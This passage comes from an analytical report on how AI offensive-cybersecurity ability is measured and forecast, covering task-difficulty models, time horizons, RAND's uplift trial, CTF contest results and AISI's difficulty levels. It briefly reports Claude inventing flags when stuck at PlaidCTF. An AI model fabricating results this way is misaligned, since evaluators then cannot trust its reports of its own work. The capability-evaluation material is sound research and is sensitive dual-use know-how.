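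Which tasks count as unsolved also depends on the test setup. BRIDGE's Cybench runs included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro and allowed 15 steps per attempt. Yet the American institute's more generous test of the older o1 had found 18 solvable tasks. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that some models may have refused requests for security reasons, and refusals make a task look harder because they count as failures. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) points out that inferred difficulty can also reflect whether a task is feasible, how strictly it is graded and how familiar it is to the models.

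The larger check used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that human annotators had sorted into four time bands.

| Annotated human time | Tasks | Share BRIDGE put in the right band |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 194 | 77% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 261 | 18% |
| 1 to 4 hours | 42 | 21% |
| Over 4 hours | 3 | 67% |

BRIDGE put 41.6% of the tasks in the right band, while always guessing "15 minutes to 1 hour" would have scored 52%. Its typical estimate did rise from each band to the next, so the estimates carried some information about the order of the tasks. But most of its estimates for the second band were too low. This suggests that its conversion to human time doesn't transfer well even between sets of software tasks, and hacking is less similar to the tasks used to set the scale.

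Difficulty estimates for the hardest tasks remain uncertain even in a newer security benchmark with many more tasks. *CWE-bench* (2026), which concentrates on defense, fitted a simpler model, with the same slope for every task, to results on 250 tasks. It estimated that 66 of them had a difficulty above the strongest agent's ability, so the agent should fail each of them more than half the time. When the model was refitted on resampled data, the number of such tasks ranged from 48 to 78.

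### Hard for people, easy for models

Difficulty estimates based only on models' results can't reveal which tasks are hard for people but easy for AI. Suppose a task takes experts eight hours, but models solve it as often as they solve 20-minute tasks. BRIDGE will estimate that it takes 20 minutes, and the error will appear only when someone compares that estimate with the time a person actually took or with an expert's score. The same problem arises when a 20-minute task is as hard for models as an eight-hour one.

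Such comparisons suggest that mismatches are common, at least for short questions. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) estimated the difficulty of questions in six datasets, using answers from more than 4,000 models for each dataset. It compared these estimates with human-based measures such as school grade, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps. Most of the correlations were weak or absent, and some were negative. The highest, between difficulty and answer length in a set of mathematics problems, was 0.56. Yet the estimates did predict the results of newer models whose answers had not been used to make them. Those models' accuracy fell steadily from the easiest questions to the hardest. The questions' difficulty for models was therefore fairly stable, but it differed from their difficulty for people.

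This result and BRIDGE's R² of 0.81 seem to conflict because the two studies measured different things. School grade and answer length are poor substitutes for working time. METR's tasks also cover a far wider range, from a single computer action to hours of research engineering, and the former should be easier for models too. BRIDGE's own fit was much weaker on Cybench, where the range is narrower. Human time may separate novice tasks from expert ones fairly well for models, but be a poor predictor of which expert tasks they will solve first.

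Human measures of difficulty can also be wrong when they disagree with models' results. *AIRTBench* (2025), a set of challenges about attacking AI systems, includes one that 82% of the people who tried it solved, in an average of 41.6 hours. Models that solved it took between 0.4 and 1.4 minutes. Judged by human time alone, this would be an expert task, but the high solve rate makes it more likely that the challenge was easy and people left it and came back. The models' results are probably the better guide here.

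In other cases, a task looks hard for AI because of the test environment. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* describes an agent that failed a reverse-engineering challenge in a contest. The program needed a graphical display, which the agent's environment lacked, and the agent used up its budget trying to make the program run. It found the flag after a person told it to analyze the code without running it, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked, and suggested inspecting more of the code. BRIDGE would have counted the original failure as evidence of a harder task.

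A slope near zero is a warning sign that testers can detect without human data. It means that strong models solve the task no more often than weak ones, perhaps because the task is broken or requires a skill that general ability doesn't capture. To find such tasks, testers need separate results for each task, and *Agent psychometrics* (2026) notes that many major benchmarks for AI agents don't publish these results.

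## Peters and Lyptus: success rates plotted against expert working time

BRIDGE took its human scale from METR's timed tasks, but METR's own method uses the times directly. METR times people on each task, has AI models attempt the same tasks, and plots each model's success rate against the human times. The plot gives the model's time horizon, which is the task length at which the model has a given chance of success, usually 50%. In July 2025 Sean Peters, a software engineer, applied the method to hacking. Lyptus Research, an AI safety organization, did the same in 2026 with help from security professionals.

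### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's tasks are software jobs such as writing a function or training a classifier. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR timed the 228 tasks in its latest set. Software engineers typically make about four attempts at each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one engineer needs 30 minutes and another needs two hours, the task's human time is one hour. METR couldn't get valid times for 29% of the tasks, for example because too few people succeeded, so it uses an expert's figure for those.

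The models get the same instructions and work alone. METR then fits this curve to each model's successes and failures:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *β*)))

This is BRIDGE's formula rearranged to give the chance of success, *P*. As before, *θ* is the model's ability and *a* is the slope, but the difficulty *β* is now the logarithm of the human time. If that logarithm is to base 2, each doubling of the task length raises *β* by one and lowers the natural logarithm of the odds of success by *a*. The chance of success is 50% when *β* equals *θ*, so the 50% horizon is 2^*θ* minutes if the human times are in minutes. The 80% horizon is shorter by 1.39/*a* doublings, because an 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39.

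A three-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person three hours. The model may need ten minutes or a whole day for the same task, so the horizon doesn't mean that it can work unattended for three hours, as *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) points out.

A model with a three-hour horizon probably solves some three-hour tasks almost every time and others almost never, rather than having a 50% chance on each. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a model's attempts at a given task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with the 60% or so expected if human time alone determined its chances. If so, repeating a failed attack in hacking would help less than a 50% success rate suggests.

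### Two models with the same easy results

Suppose two models both solve 90% of five-minute tasks. Their odds of success are 9 to 1, which has a natural logarithm of 2.2. Dividing 2.2 by the slope gives the number of doublings in task length before the chance of success drops to 50%. If one model has a slope of 0.4 and the other a slope of 1.0, the first drops to 50% after 5.5 doublings and the second after 2.2.

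| | Slope of 0.4 | Slope of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2.5-minute tasks | 93% | 96% |
| Success on 5-minute tasks | 90% | 90% |
| Success on 20-minute tasks | 80% | 55% |
| Success on 8-hour tasks | 39% | 1% |
| 50% horizon | 3 hours 45 minutes | 23 minutes |

Easy tasks can't separate these models. On a hundred 2.5-minute tasks, the model that does far worse on long tasks is expected to solve three more than the other, a difference that chance could easily hide. Twenty-minute tasks would separate them clearly. To estimate the slope, a tester needs tasks that the model sometimes fails, but these don't have to be expert tasks.

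METR originally gave each model its own slope, but later work at METR found that one slope shared by all models predicted results better. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed this with 26 models, finding that the shared slope did better on 11 of 12 accuracy measures. If the same holds for hacking, testers could learn the slope from earlier models and use it to estimate a new model's horizon from its results on easy tasks, as long as the easy test isn't saturated.

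Both methods also assume that a model's log-odds of success fall by the same amount each time task length doubles. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this straight line with a flexible curve, which predicted results better. On METR's tasks, the curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task is barely harder for a model than a 2-minute one. Extending a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes much less improvement than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR's longest tasks take about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the same pattern continues beyond that.

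*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fits a different curve, in which success decays exponentially with human time, to results on a well-known collection of mathematical programming problems. In the simplest version of such a curve, every extra minute of work carries the same risk of failure. A model that solves 90% of five-minute tasks would then have a 50% horizon of 33 minutes and about one chance in 25,000 of completing an eight-hour task. If we knew this curve was right, results on easy tasks alone would be enough to predict success on hard ones. On Project Euler, the exponential curve and METR's gave similar model rankings and horizons of the same order of magnitude, so that data doesn't clearly favor either.

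### Peters's six-minute horizon

Peters ran nine models on 552 tasks from five benchmarks: CyBashBench, NL2Bash, InterCode-CTF, NYU CTF Bench and Cybench. The first two consist of terminal exercises, such as filling in a missing part of a command. InterCode-CTF has beginner challenges from picoCTF, a platform aimed at high-school and other students, and NYU CTF Bench has challenges from CSAW, a university contest.

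The best models of mid-2025 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a human expert about six minutes. This task length, called the time horizon, had been doubling roughly every five months since 2019. METR's estimate of the horizon for software tasks was then about an hour, ten times as long. Peters suggests that hacking may be harder for models because one wrong step can ruin an attack and targets give little feedback, whereas a programmer can usually find and fix mistakes.

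The human times are the weakest part of the study. Only Cybench had recorded times, which were first solve times. Peters estimated the rest from a few reference tasks (Cybench tasks for the other CTF challenges) and used Claude Opus 4 to extend the estimates to the remaining tasks. Peters is not a security professional and relied more on the model as tasks became longer.

Each model made one attempt per task, with at most 15 or 25 tool calls on the CTF challenges. The small o4-mini slightly outperformed o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Peters attributes to chance. At most 90 of the 552 tasks were longer than ten minutes, so a few lucky or unlucky attempts on these could noticeably change a strong model's horizon.

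Peters measured how well human time predicted success by calculating a pseudo-R² for each model's curve, which compares the curve with a flat line at the model's average success rate. A value of 0 means that human time doesn't help, and 1 means perfect prediction. The values were between 0.25 and 0.40, which researchers generally consider good for this measure. But the tasks ranged from about a second to 25 hours of human time, and the shortest ones tested knowledge of commands rather than hacking. A curve can fit these tasks fairly well just by separating terminal exercises from CTF challenges, so the fit is weak evidence that human time separates novice hacking tasks from expert ones.

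The same problem affects the trend. Peters fitted it to seven models, with none between GPT-3.5 in March 2022 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, partly because developers had withdrawn older models such as GPT-4. Peters gave GPT-2 and GPT-3 zeros on all CTF challenges without testing them, which is reasonable for models that weak. Their horizons therefore came from success on terminal exercises, while those of the newest models depended on CTF challenges. As a result, the five-month doubling time partly reflects how hard Peters judged CTF challenges to be compared with terminal exercises.

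### Lyptus's three-hour horizon

In November 2025, Peters and Jack Payne announced plans to extend the study with three to five attempts per task, time estimates from a paid security expert, and two more benchmarks, CVE-Bench and CyberGym, which use real flaws in real software. The Lyptus study used these two benchmarks along with the original five. Its dataset has 291 tasks, and ten offensive security professionals calibrated the time estimates.

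Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, quotes the main results from Lyptus's report, *Offensive Cybersecurity Time Horizons*. The 50% horizon was 3.1 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex and 3.2 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Horizons had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, or every 5.7 months counting only models released since 2024. GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 were both above both trend lines. GLM-5, the most recent open-weight model in the study, was 5.7 months behind the leading closed models.

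METR now also estimates faster growth for software. *metr time horizons now 10x year* reports that an update with more long tasks and fewer flawed ones gave a much shorter doubling time for models since 2024 than the earlier seven months. The tenfold yearly growth in the title would mean a doubling about every three and a half months.

Peters found a doubling time of five months for the whole period since 2019, while Lyptus found 9.8 months for the same period. Lyptus's other figure, 5.7 months, is closer to Peters's but covers a different period. The two hacking studies therefore disagree considerably about the early years. Lyptus's series starts at 30 seconds with GPT-2, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Running Peters's trend backwards from six minutes would give GPT-2 a horizon of a small fraction of a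 second.

The results above come from attempts limited to two million tokens. With ten million, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, The Decoder reports. The Lyptus researchers take this as a sign that they are still underestimating the rate of progress. The 3.1-hour figure understated what the model could do, but the estimated rate would rise only if newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do. That is plausible, since a weak model may get stuck long before it runs out of tokens, but one model's result isn't enough to establish it.

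The 10.5-hour horizon may be too high. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an unsigned web summary of the study, describes the larger-budget run as a retry of the tasks that GPT-5.3 Codex had failed. If so, the model kept its earlier successes and got a second attempt at the rest. With a slope of 0.5, a second independent attempt at each failed task would raise a 3.1-hour horizon to about 10.5 hours even without a larger budget. METR's data suggest that repeated attempts are far from independent, so the second attempts probably explain only part of the rise.

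The longest human time in the summary is 6.8 hours, so a 10.5-hour horizon comes from extending the curve past the hardest tasks tested. METR has a similar problem with software. According to *The Customer Is the Builder*, its trend fit leaves out models whose 50% horizon exceeds 16 hours.

### The tenfold gap between forecast and result

Extrapolating from Peters's results alone gives a horizon of about 18 minutes for GPT-5.3 Codex and Opus 4.6. These models came out in February 2026, eight months after the newest model Peters tested, and at five months per doubling, a 6-minute horizon grows about threefold in that time. Lyptus found 3.1 hours, about ten times as much.

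Much of this gap comes from changes in how the researchers assigned human times. The table compares the unsigned summary's range for each benchmark with Peters's.

| Benchmark | Human times, Peters (2025) | Human times, Lyptus (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| CyBashBench | 1 to 30 seconds | 5 seconds to 5.6 minutes |
| NL2Bash | 4 seconds to 4 minutes | 9.5 seconds to 18.3 minutes |
| InterCode-CTF | 10 seconds to 10 minutes | 4.5 to 41.3 minutes |
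| NYU CTF Bench | 2 minutes to 6 hours | 35.4 minutes to 6.8 hours |
| Cybench | 2 minutes to 25 hours | 37.4 minutes to 6.3 hours |

The midpoint of the range on a logarithmic scale rose about tenfold for InterCode-CTF, more than fourfold for NYU CTF Bench and about twofold for Cybench. A model that solved the same challenges in both years would therefore have a much longer horizon in the second study. Some of the shift may come from a different selection of tasks, because Lyptus used only 291 in total and may have left out the easiest and hardest ones.

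The Cybench row also shows how much measures of human solving time can differ. The hardest task took 750 times as long as the easiest by first solve time, but only about ten times as long in the new estimates. This is consistent with the known weaknesses of first solve times, which can be shorter because elite teams work fast, or longer because teams wait or work on other challenges. If expert working time is the better measure, the gap between Cybench's easy and hard tasks is much smaller than first solve times suggested.

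Lyptus's own trend offers another way to divide the gap. At 5.7 months per doubling, horizons grow about 2.6-fold in eight months, so a model at 3.1 hours in February 2026 would have had a predecessor at about 70 minutes in June 2025. Peters measured six minutes for the best models of that time. On these assumptions, the difference in methods explains the entire remaining gap, which is about twelvefold. Palisade Research's estimate from a live contest in 2025, about an hour of a median participant's time, also supports a figure well above six minutes.

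However, the two new models were above Lyptus's trend, and other results suggest unusually fast progress in those months. Peters and Payne note that scores on OpenAI's internal CTF challenges rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. Even with a slope as steep as 1.0, this rise implies more than two doublings of the horizon in three months. If horizons grew sixfold between June 2025 and February 2026, rather than threefold as forecast, faster progress would explain a factor of two and changed methods a factor of five.

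So most of the tenfold gap probably comes from changed methods. Lyptus used new human times and replaced Peters's limit of 15 or 25 tool calls with a budget of two million tokens. The new limit alone may have let models finish longer attacks. Only a test of the same models on the same tasks, with both sets of human times and both limits, could show how much each change contributed.

Forecasts of expert performance depend heavily on the starting point. Peters's horizon and doubling time imply that a model will complete two-day tasks (16 working hours) half the time by mid-2028. Lyptus's 3.1-hour horizon and 5.7-month doubling time give spring 2027, and starting from 10.5 hours instead gives early summer 2026. The doubling times are almost the same, so nearly all of the two-year difference comes from disagreement about how good the models already were.

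### Where human time predicts less

All of these forecasts assume that longer tasks are harder for models in a regular way. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found little relation between human time and success in tests of video understanding. XLANG Lab's *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) examines the assumption for general computer use, where an agent works from screenshots in ordinary desktop programs and websites. It contains 108 tasks, such as filing an expense claim with evidence from email, bank records and an earlier report. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes in the older OSWorld.

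Scores on the older test were a poor guide to scores on the new one. In June 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 solved 83.5% of a verified version of the older test but only 20.6% of OSWorld 2.0. Task length matters, since no model in the comparison completed a task longer than 163 minutes. But GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed only 20 to 24% of tasks under 45 minutes. Besides being longer, the new tasks spread information across several programs, and some change while the agent is working.

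XLANG Lab also compared how difficult individual tasks were for people and for agents. It classified tasks as easy for people if they took under half an hour and hard if they took over two hours, and it used agents' average partial scores to classify difficulty for agents. Of the tasks that were hard for people, 76.3% were also hard for agents. But of the tasks that were easy for people, only 11.1% were easy for agents and 44.4% were hard for them. Those last two percentages equal one ninth and four ninths, so there may have been as few as nine easy tasks. XLANG Lab acknowledges that its thresholds are arbitrary, and different ones would change the percentages.

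Some of the reasons are specific to working from screenshots. One booking website shows a moving pop-up that a person closes without thinking, but by the time the agent clicks the close button, the button has moved. Most hacking tests consist of commands and text, so failures like this should matter less there. The agents also forgot details they had found earlier, overlooked new information and submitted work without checking it. These weaknesses are more relevant to a long attack on a network. XLANG Lab concludes that time-horizon trends from software "transfer only partially" to computer use.

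In text-based office work, by contrast, a study from MIT found that AI success fell only slowly as tasks got longer. Workers judged AI output on about 3,000 tasks from real occupations, and the output only had to be minimally sufficient to count as a success. Clark quotes the study's finding that by the third quarter of 2025, leading models succeeded at 70% of one-hour tasks and 50% of one-week tasks.

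We can calculate rough slopes from published pairs of success rates like these. The last column of the table shows the prediction from each slope for the earlier example, a model that solves 90% of five-minute tasks.

| Type of task | Success rates | Slope per doubling | Predicted success on 8-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's software tasks, as estimated by BRIDGE | 80% at 54 minutes, 50% at 1.4 hours | 2.2 | Almost 0% |
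| GDPval's professional tasks, as estimated by BRIDGE | 80% at 20 minutes, 50% at 1.8 hours | 0.57 | 17% |
| Computer use, older and newer OSWorld | 83.5% at 2 minutes, 20.6% at 1.6 hours | 0.53 | 21% |
| Text-based office work, MIT | 70% at 1 hour, 50% at 40 hours | 0.16 | 76% |

Each slope comes from only two points, and the studies graded success differently. BRIDGE's slopes may also be too steep, because it infers human times from models' results, which hides differences between what is hard for humans and what is hard for models. Even so, the slopes differ too much for a forecaster to apply one from software or office work to hacking. AISI calls time horizons "inexact predictors of performance", but still uses them in its own hacking tests to track trends.

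## RAND and live contests: people and AI on the same challenges

Most of the human times in the two hacking studies are estimates. A more direct approach is to give people and AI the same challenges and record who solves them. The research institute RAND gave challenges to people in a controlled trial, then gave the same challenges to AI agents. Hacking contests offer the same comparison with thousands of people, though the organizers have less control over who enters and what help they use.

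### RAND's trial with 157 people

AISI commissioned RAND to find out how much AI helps attackers who aren't experts. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on a randomized trial that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. The 157 participants included novices and "technical" people, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. Half could use AI chatbots, including GPT-5, o3, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other half had no AI. All participants had eight hours to work on three attack chains, each a series of questions that led to a complete attack. The challenges covered network operations, attacks on operating systems, and finding and exploiting flaws.

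On the easiest chain, the completion rate with AI access was 18 percentage points higher for novices and 5 points higher for technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. The benefits were generally not statistically significant, but the trial was too small to detect moderate ones. Even if half the participants were novices and all of them tried the easiest chain, an 18-point difference would have a margin of error of about 20 points, so the true benefit for novices could have been zero or twice the estimate.

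AI helped novices most with the first questions in a chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this help "onboarding" because it gave people basic skills or the motivation to continue. Refusals slowed people down. Half of those with AI access had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-ups.

AI didn't help any more novices complete the harder chains, so someone who expected it to after seeing only the easiest chain would have been too optimistic. But as with the tasks that no model solved in BRIDGE, the failures don't show how much too difficult the harder chains were.

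### The retest with Claude Code

In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold that lets a model run commands by itself. It solved every challenge in under an hour using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, for less than $20 in all. The prompts contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and the people supervising it stepped in mainly when a process hung.

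RAND published the trial in May 2026 and the retest in June. Opus 4.6 had come out in February, so the trial's results on what novices could do with AI were out of date before they were published. Predicting from the failures on the harder chains that novices would need years to attempt such attacks would have been badly wrong.

The retest doesn't show how much of the change came from better models. The trial used 2025 models as chatbots, with a person deciding what to ask and carrying out the advice. The retest used 2026 models as agents, which ran the commands themselves. To separate the two changes, RAND would need results from the older models as agents and the newer ones as chatbots. The switch to agents probably mattered a lot. When Anthropic entered Claude in a student contest in 2025, it progressed most slowly while a researcher was copying challenges into a chat window, and did much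 better with direct access to a computer full of hacking tools.

Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model use another model's earlier progress on the target. The time and cost figures for that solution are therefore too low, although an AI model still did the earlier work.

We also can't turn the retest results into a time horizon. Almost no one finished the harder chains, so we have no reliable human time for them. Eight hours wasn't enough for most non-experts, but a professional might have needed only one.

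RAND's researchers concluded that CTF challenges might be close to saturation, and that cyber ranges without active defenders might soon follow. About five months later, two OpenAI models beat AISI's hardest range, according to *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026).

### Claude in beginner and elite contests

RAND's trial tested different people at different skill levels. In 2025, Anthropic instead varied the difficulty of the contests, entering Claude in events that ranged from a high-school competition to the qualifier for DEF CON's CTF, one of the hardest in the world. The challenges were new, so Claude couldn't have memorized their solutions.

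| Contest (2025) | Entrants | Challenges Claude solved | Claude's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| PicoCTF, March | Mainly high-school students | 32 of 41 | 297th of 10,460 |
| AI vs. Humans, March | Enthusiasts and AI agents | 19 of 20 | 30th of 161 |
| PlaidCTF, April | Strong international teams | 0 | Not given |
| DEF CON qualifier, April | Strong international teams | 0 | Not given |
| Airbnb, June | Invited teams from technology companies | 15 of 30 | 39th of about 180 |

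The first four contests took place within six weeks, so Claude's ability probably changed little between them. Anthropic doesn't name the versions it used. The Airbnb entry may have run on a stronger model, because Claude 4 came out in May.

Claude ranked in the top 3% of more than 10,000 teams at PicoCTF but solved nothing at the two elite contests, PlaidCTF and the DEF CON qualifier. The PicoCTF ranking was misleading because so many entrants were beginners. Claude's nine failures there were a better warning, since PicoCTF's challenges range from beginner to expert level. Anthropic did expect Claude to do badly in the DEF CON qualifier, but because of the PlaidCTF result a week earlier.

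Two scores of zero don't prove that the trend breaks at expert level. Suppose Claude's true success rate in the elite contests was 5%. Its odds of success would have fallen from 3.6:1 at PicoCTF to 1:19, a factor of 68. Lyptus's estimates for older picoCTF challenges center on about 14 minutes of expert time. If the log-odds of success fall by 0.7 with each doubling of expert time, a smooth decline would produce the same drop if the elite challenges took about 15 hours each. If the log-odds fall by 1.0 per doubling, the challenges would need to take only about four hours. Either length is possible in a weekend contest. About 70% of the teams at PlaidCTF also solved nothing.

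The Airbnb contest shows a similar limit within a single event, as extra time helped Claude little once it had solved the challenges it could do. Claude solved 13 challenges in the first hour and reached fourth place, but it solved only two more in the next two days, while human teams kept solving challenges and overtook it. At PlaidCTF, Claude invented flags when it was stuck, according to the abstract of an Anthropic researcher's 2025 DEF CON talk, *Claude--Climbing a CTF Scoreboard Near You*.

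Claude usually struggled with the same challenges as people did. No other AI team solved the one challenge it failed in the AI vs. Humans contest, and only about 14% of human teams did, the lowest rate for any challenge. But some of Claude's failures were unrelated to what people find difficult. In a network defense contest, one server showed every visitor an animated aquarium made of text. The fish filled Claude's working memory, so it lost track of its task and never managed to log in.

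### The same agents a week apart

Palisade Research organized the AI side of two contests, AI vs. Humans and, the following week, Cyber Apocalypse. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* gives results for three agents that entered both.

| Agent | AI vs. Humans (20 challenges) | Cyber Apocalypse (62 challenges) |
|---|---|---|
| CAI | 19 (95%) | 20 (32%) |
| Palisade's Claude Code | 19 (95%) | 5 (8%) |
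| Palisade's React&Plan | 14 (70%) | 2 (3%) |

CAI and Palisade's Claude Code tied in the first contest, but CAI solved four times as many challenges in the second. The first contest was too easy to separate them, or to show whether more work on a scaffold improved results. CAI's developers spent about 500 hours on their scaffold, while another entrant also solved 19 challenges after 17 hours of work.

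Harder challenges only partly explain the drop. Palisade had limited the first contest to cryptography and reverse engineering that agents could do on their own machines, and aimed for a difficulty at which React&Plan would solve about half. About two thirds of the Cyber Apocalypse challenges required the agent to interact with another computer, which Palisade hadn't designed its scaffold to do. Even among the other third, about 21 challenges, its Claude Code agent solved at most a quarter. High scores on one kind of task did little to predict performance on tasks that needed an additional ability, even a fairly basic one.

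### Whose hour?

Cyber Apocalypse also gave Palisade a large set of human times. Hack The Box, the organizer, measures how long the median participant takes on each challenge, from first opening the files or starting the target machine to submitting the flag. Palisade applied METR's method to these times to get its one-hour horizon.

Unlike first solve times, these times exclude any delay before a participant opens the challenge, but they still include meals and sleep. They also cover only people who submitted the flag. If only the strongest participants solve a hard challenge, the median understates how long the average entrant would need.

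The horizon depends heavily on whose time the researchers use. If a set of challenges takes a median entrant 60 minutes, a hired professional 25 and the winning team 8, a model that solves half of them has a horizon of 60, 25 or 8 minutes, depending on the reference group. At Lyptus's recent doubling time of 5.7 months, the gap between 8 and 60 minutes equals almost 17 months of AI progress.

This probably explains part of the gap between Palisade's figure of one hour and Peters's six-minute estimate from the same year, since Peters used the first team's times for Cybench. The Decoder notes that Lyptus's figure of about three hours for Opus 4.6 is based on human experts' times. It would presumably be higher if it were based on ordinary contestants' times.

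Palisade recalculated its horizon with different shares of the top human teams as the "experts" and found that the estimates kept "a similar order of magnitude", though they could still differ several-fold. The paper is also inconsistent about which group its main one-hour figure is based on. The text says a median participant, but the caption of the chart showing the figure says the top 1% of human teams.

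The choice of reference group can also change the slope. Suppose an easy task takes experts 5 minutes and novices 15, while a hard one takes experts an hour and novices ten hours. The hard task is 12 times as long as the easy one for experts but 40 times as long for novices. The same fall in a model's success is therefore spread over 3.6 doublings of expert time or 5.3 doublings of novice time, so a slope of 1.0 on the expert scale becomes about 0.67 on the novice scale. This means slopes from studies with different reference groups are not interchangeable, even when the tasks are the same. Novice times can't provide a usable scale for tasks like RAND's harder chains, which novices almost never finish.

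How good a model's rank looks also depends on which teams are counted. CAI placed 859th in Cyber Apocalypse, which was in roughly the top 10% of registered teams but only about the top 21% of teams that solved at least one challenge.

### Contests in 2026

By spring 2026, agents could solve nearly every challenge in contests of easy to medium difficulty. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) reports that at BSidesSF, a contest in San Francisco, only the winning team came close to solving all the challenges in 2025, but 16 teams solved all of them in 2026, and the top ten had fully automated the work. An Include Security employee solved almost every challenge with Opus 4.6, a one-sentence prompt and occasional guidance. In *24 Hours, 40 Challenges*, Qiushi reports that a team of agents he developed ran unattended for 24 hours at another contest, BearcatCTF, solved 40 of 44 challenges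 and came 20th of 362 teams.

Include Security wrote in April 2026 that AI couldn't solve most challenges by itself at two of the hardest contests, hxp and DEF CON, although it had apparently solved hxp's cryptography challenges the previous December. Experienced players told the firm that models struggled with poorly documented software, especially where the documentation contradicted the code. So there was still a gap between ordinary and elite contests, as in Claude's 2025 results, but it now appeared at a higher level of difficulty.

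AI performance was also rising fast. *The CTF scene is dead* (2026), an essay by a player from a leading international team, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 could solve almost every medium challenge and some hard ones when it came out in late 2025. By May 2026, GPT-5.5 could solve some challenges in Hack The Box's top category, "Insane", from a single prompt. This is one player's impression, but it suggests that success on medium challenges was a fairly good early warning of success on hard ones.

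In July 2026, an autonomous "AI Hacker" took part in the finals of Codegate, a leading hacking contest in Seoul. The Korea Times' *Mind against machine* (2026) reports that the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology and the Codegate Security Forum developed it. *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직* (유, 2026) reports that it came 18th in the general division. CTFtime, a site that tracks contests, lists 20 places for finalist teams, so the AI finished near the bottom, but those teams were the best of a large international field. The AI entered as a guest, so its result doesn't show whether it would have qualified. Its human opponents also used AI, and according to 유, skill in combining several AI models decided who won.

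A challenge from the May 2026 DEF CON qualifier shows how agents can fail even when people help them. *DEF CON Quals 2026* (2026), by pwn de queijo, a Brazilian team that came 28th of 686, describes working on a recording of radio signals from devices that students use to answer quizzes. The team assumed the signals had to contain student IDs, because a real system would need them. An agent then sorted the tones into a tidy but wrong set of 32, and other agents quickly tried many ways of decoding them, but they were working from a wrong assumption. Each tone stood directly for a character, and the flag appeared once the solver discarded everything except lowercase letters and underscores. The team considers the challenge badly designed, so it is weak evidence about expert hacking in general.

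AI also seems to bring weaker teams closer to strong ones. In NeuroGrid, a Hack The Box contest in November 2025, 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not (Mitchell 2026, *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*). Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that the AI-assisted teams had 3.2 times the solve rate of the others across the whole field, but only 1.69 times among the top 5%. One human-only team solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI-assisted team solved 32. Teams chose whether to use AI, so skill and preparation may account for some of these differences. Mitchell's article reports that elite teams gained the most when measured by output in a fixed time, which is the opposite pattern. AI may therefore help the best teams mainly by making them faster at challenges they could solve anyway.

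Live opponents remained difficult for AI in spring 2026. The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic's team of up to 32 agents came seventh of 11 at a US student contest in defending networks. The other ten teams each had eight students and had won regional contests. Defense requires different skills from attack, but unlike ordinary CTF challenges, this contest included an adversary who reacted.

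The spread of AI also makes new contest times less useful as a measure of human difficulty. In Hack The Box's 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, 17 of the top 25 teams used agents. The median solve came 13.8 hours into the contest, compared with 26 hours two years earlier, according to Help Net Security. The challenges and entrants had changed too, so AI may not be the only cause. A first solve time of four minutes may now mean only that a team's agent found the flag, so a benchmark that used such times would partly measure difficulty for AI.

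Some organizers have responded by banning AI. LakeCTF's *The no-LLM policy* rules out even automatic code completion. Such rules are almost impossible to enforce online, as *The CTF scene is dead* points out. In *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund*, Debono suggests holding more contests on site, where organizers can control which tools people use. Researchers who want new solve times from people working without AI will probably need similar supervision.

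## The AI Security Institute's four difficulty levels

Contest results depend on who enters and which tools they use. AISI, which commissioned RAND's trial, avoids this problem by having specialists rate the difficulty of its tasks. Its published results cover models from GPT-3.5 Turbo in late 2022 to Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. That period is long enough to check whether success at the easier levels gave useful warning of success at the harder ones.

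### How AISI sets the levels

AISI calls its suite "narrow" because each task tests specific skills, such as reverse engineering or attacking a website, rather than a complete attack on a network. The full suite has 96 tasks. AISI uses a 70-task version to compare new models with older ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* breaks this version down by level.

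| Level | Tasks | Human skill needed |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | 18 | A technical background but little security experience |
| Apprentice | 25 | Roughly 1 to 3 years in cybersecurity |
| Practitioner | 19 | 3 to 10 years |
| Expert | 8 | More than 10 years |

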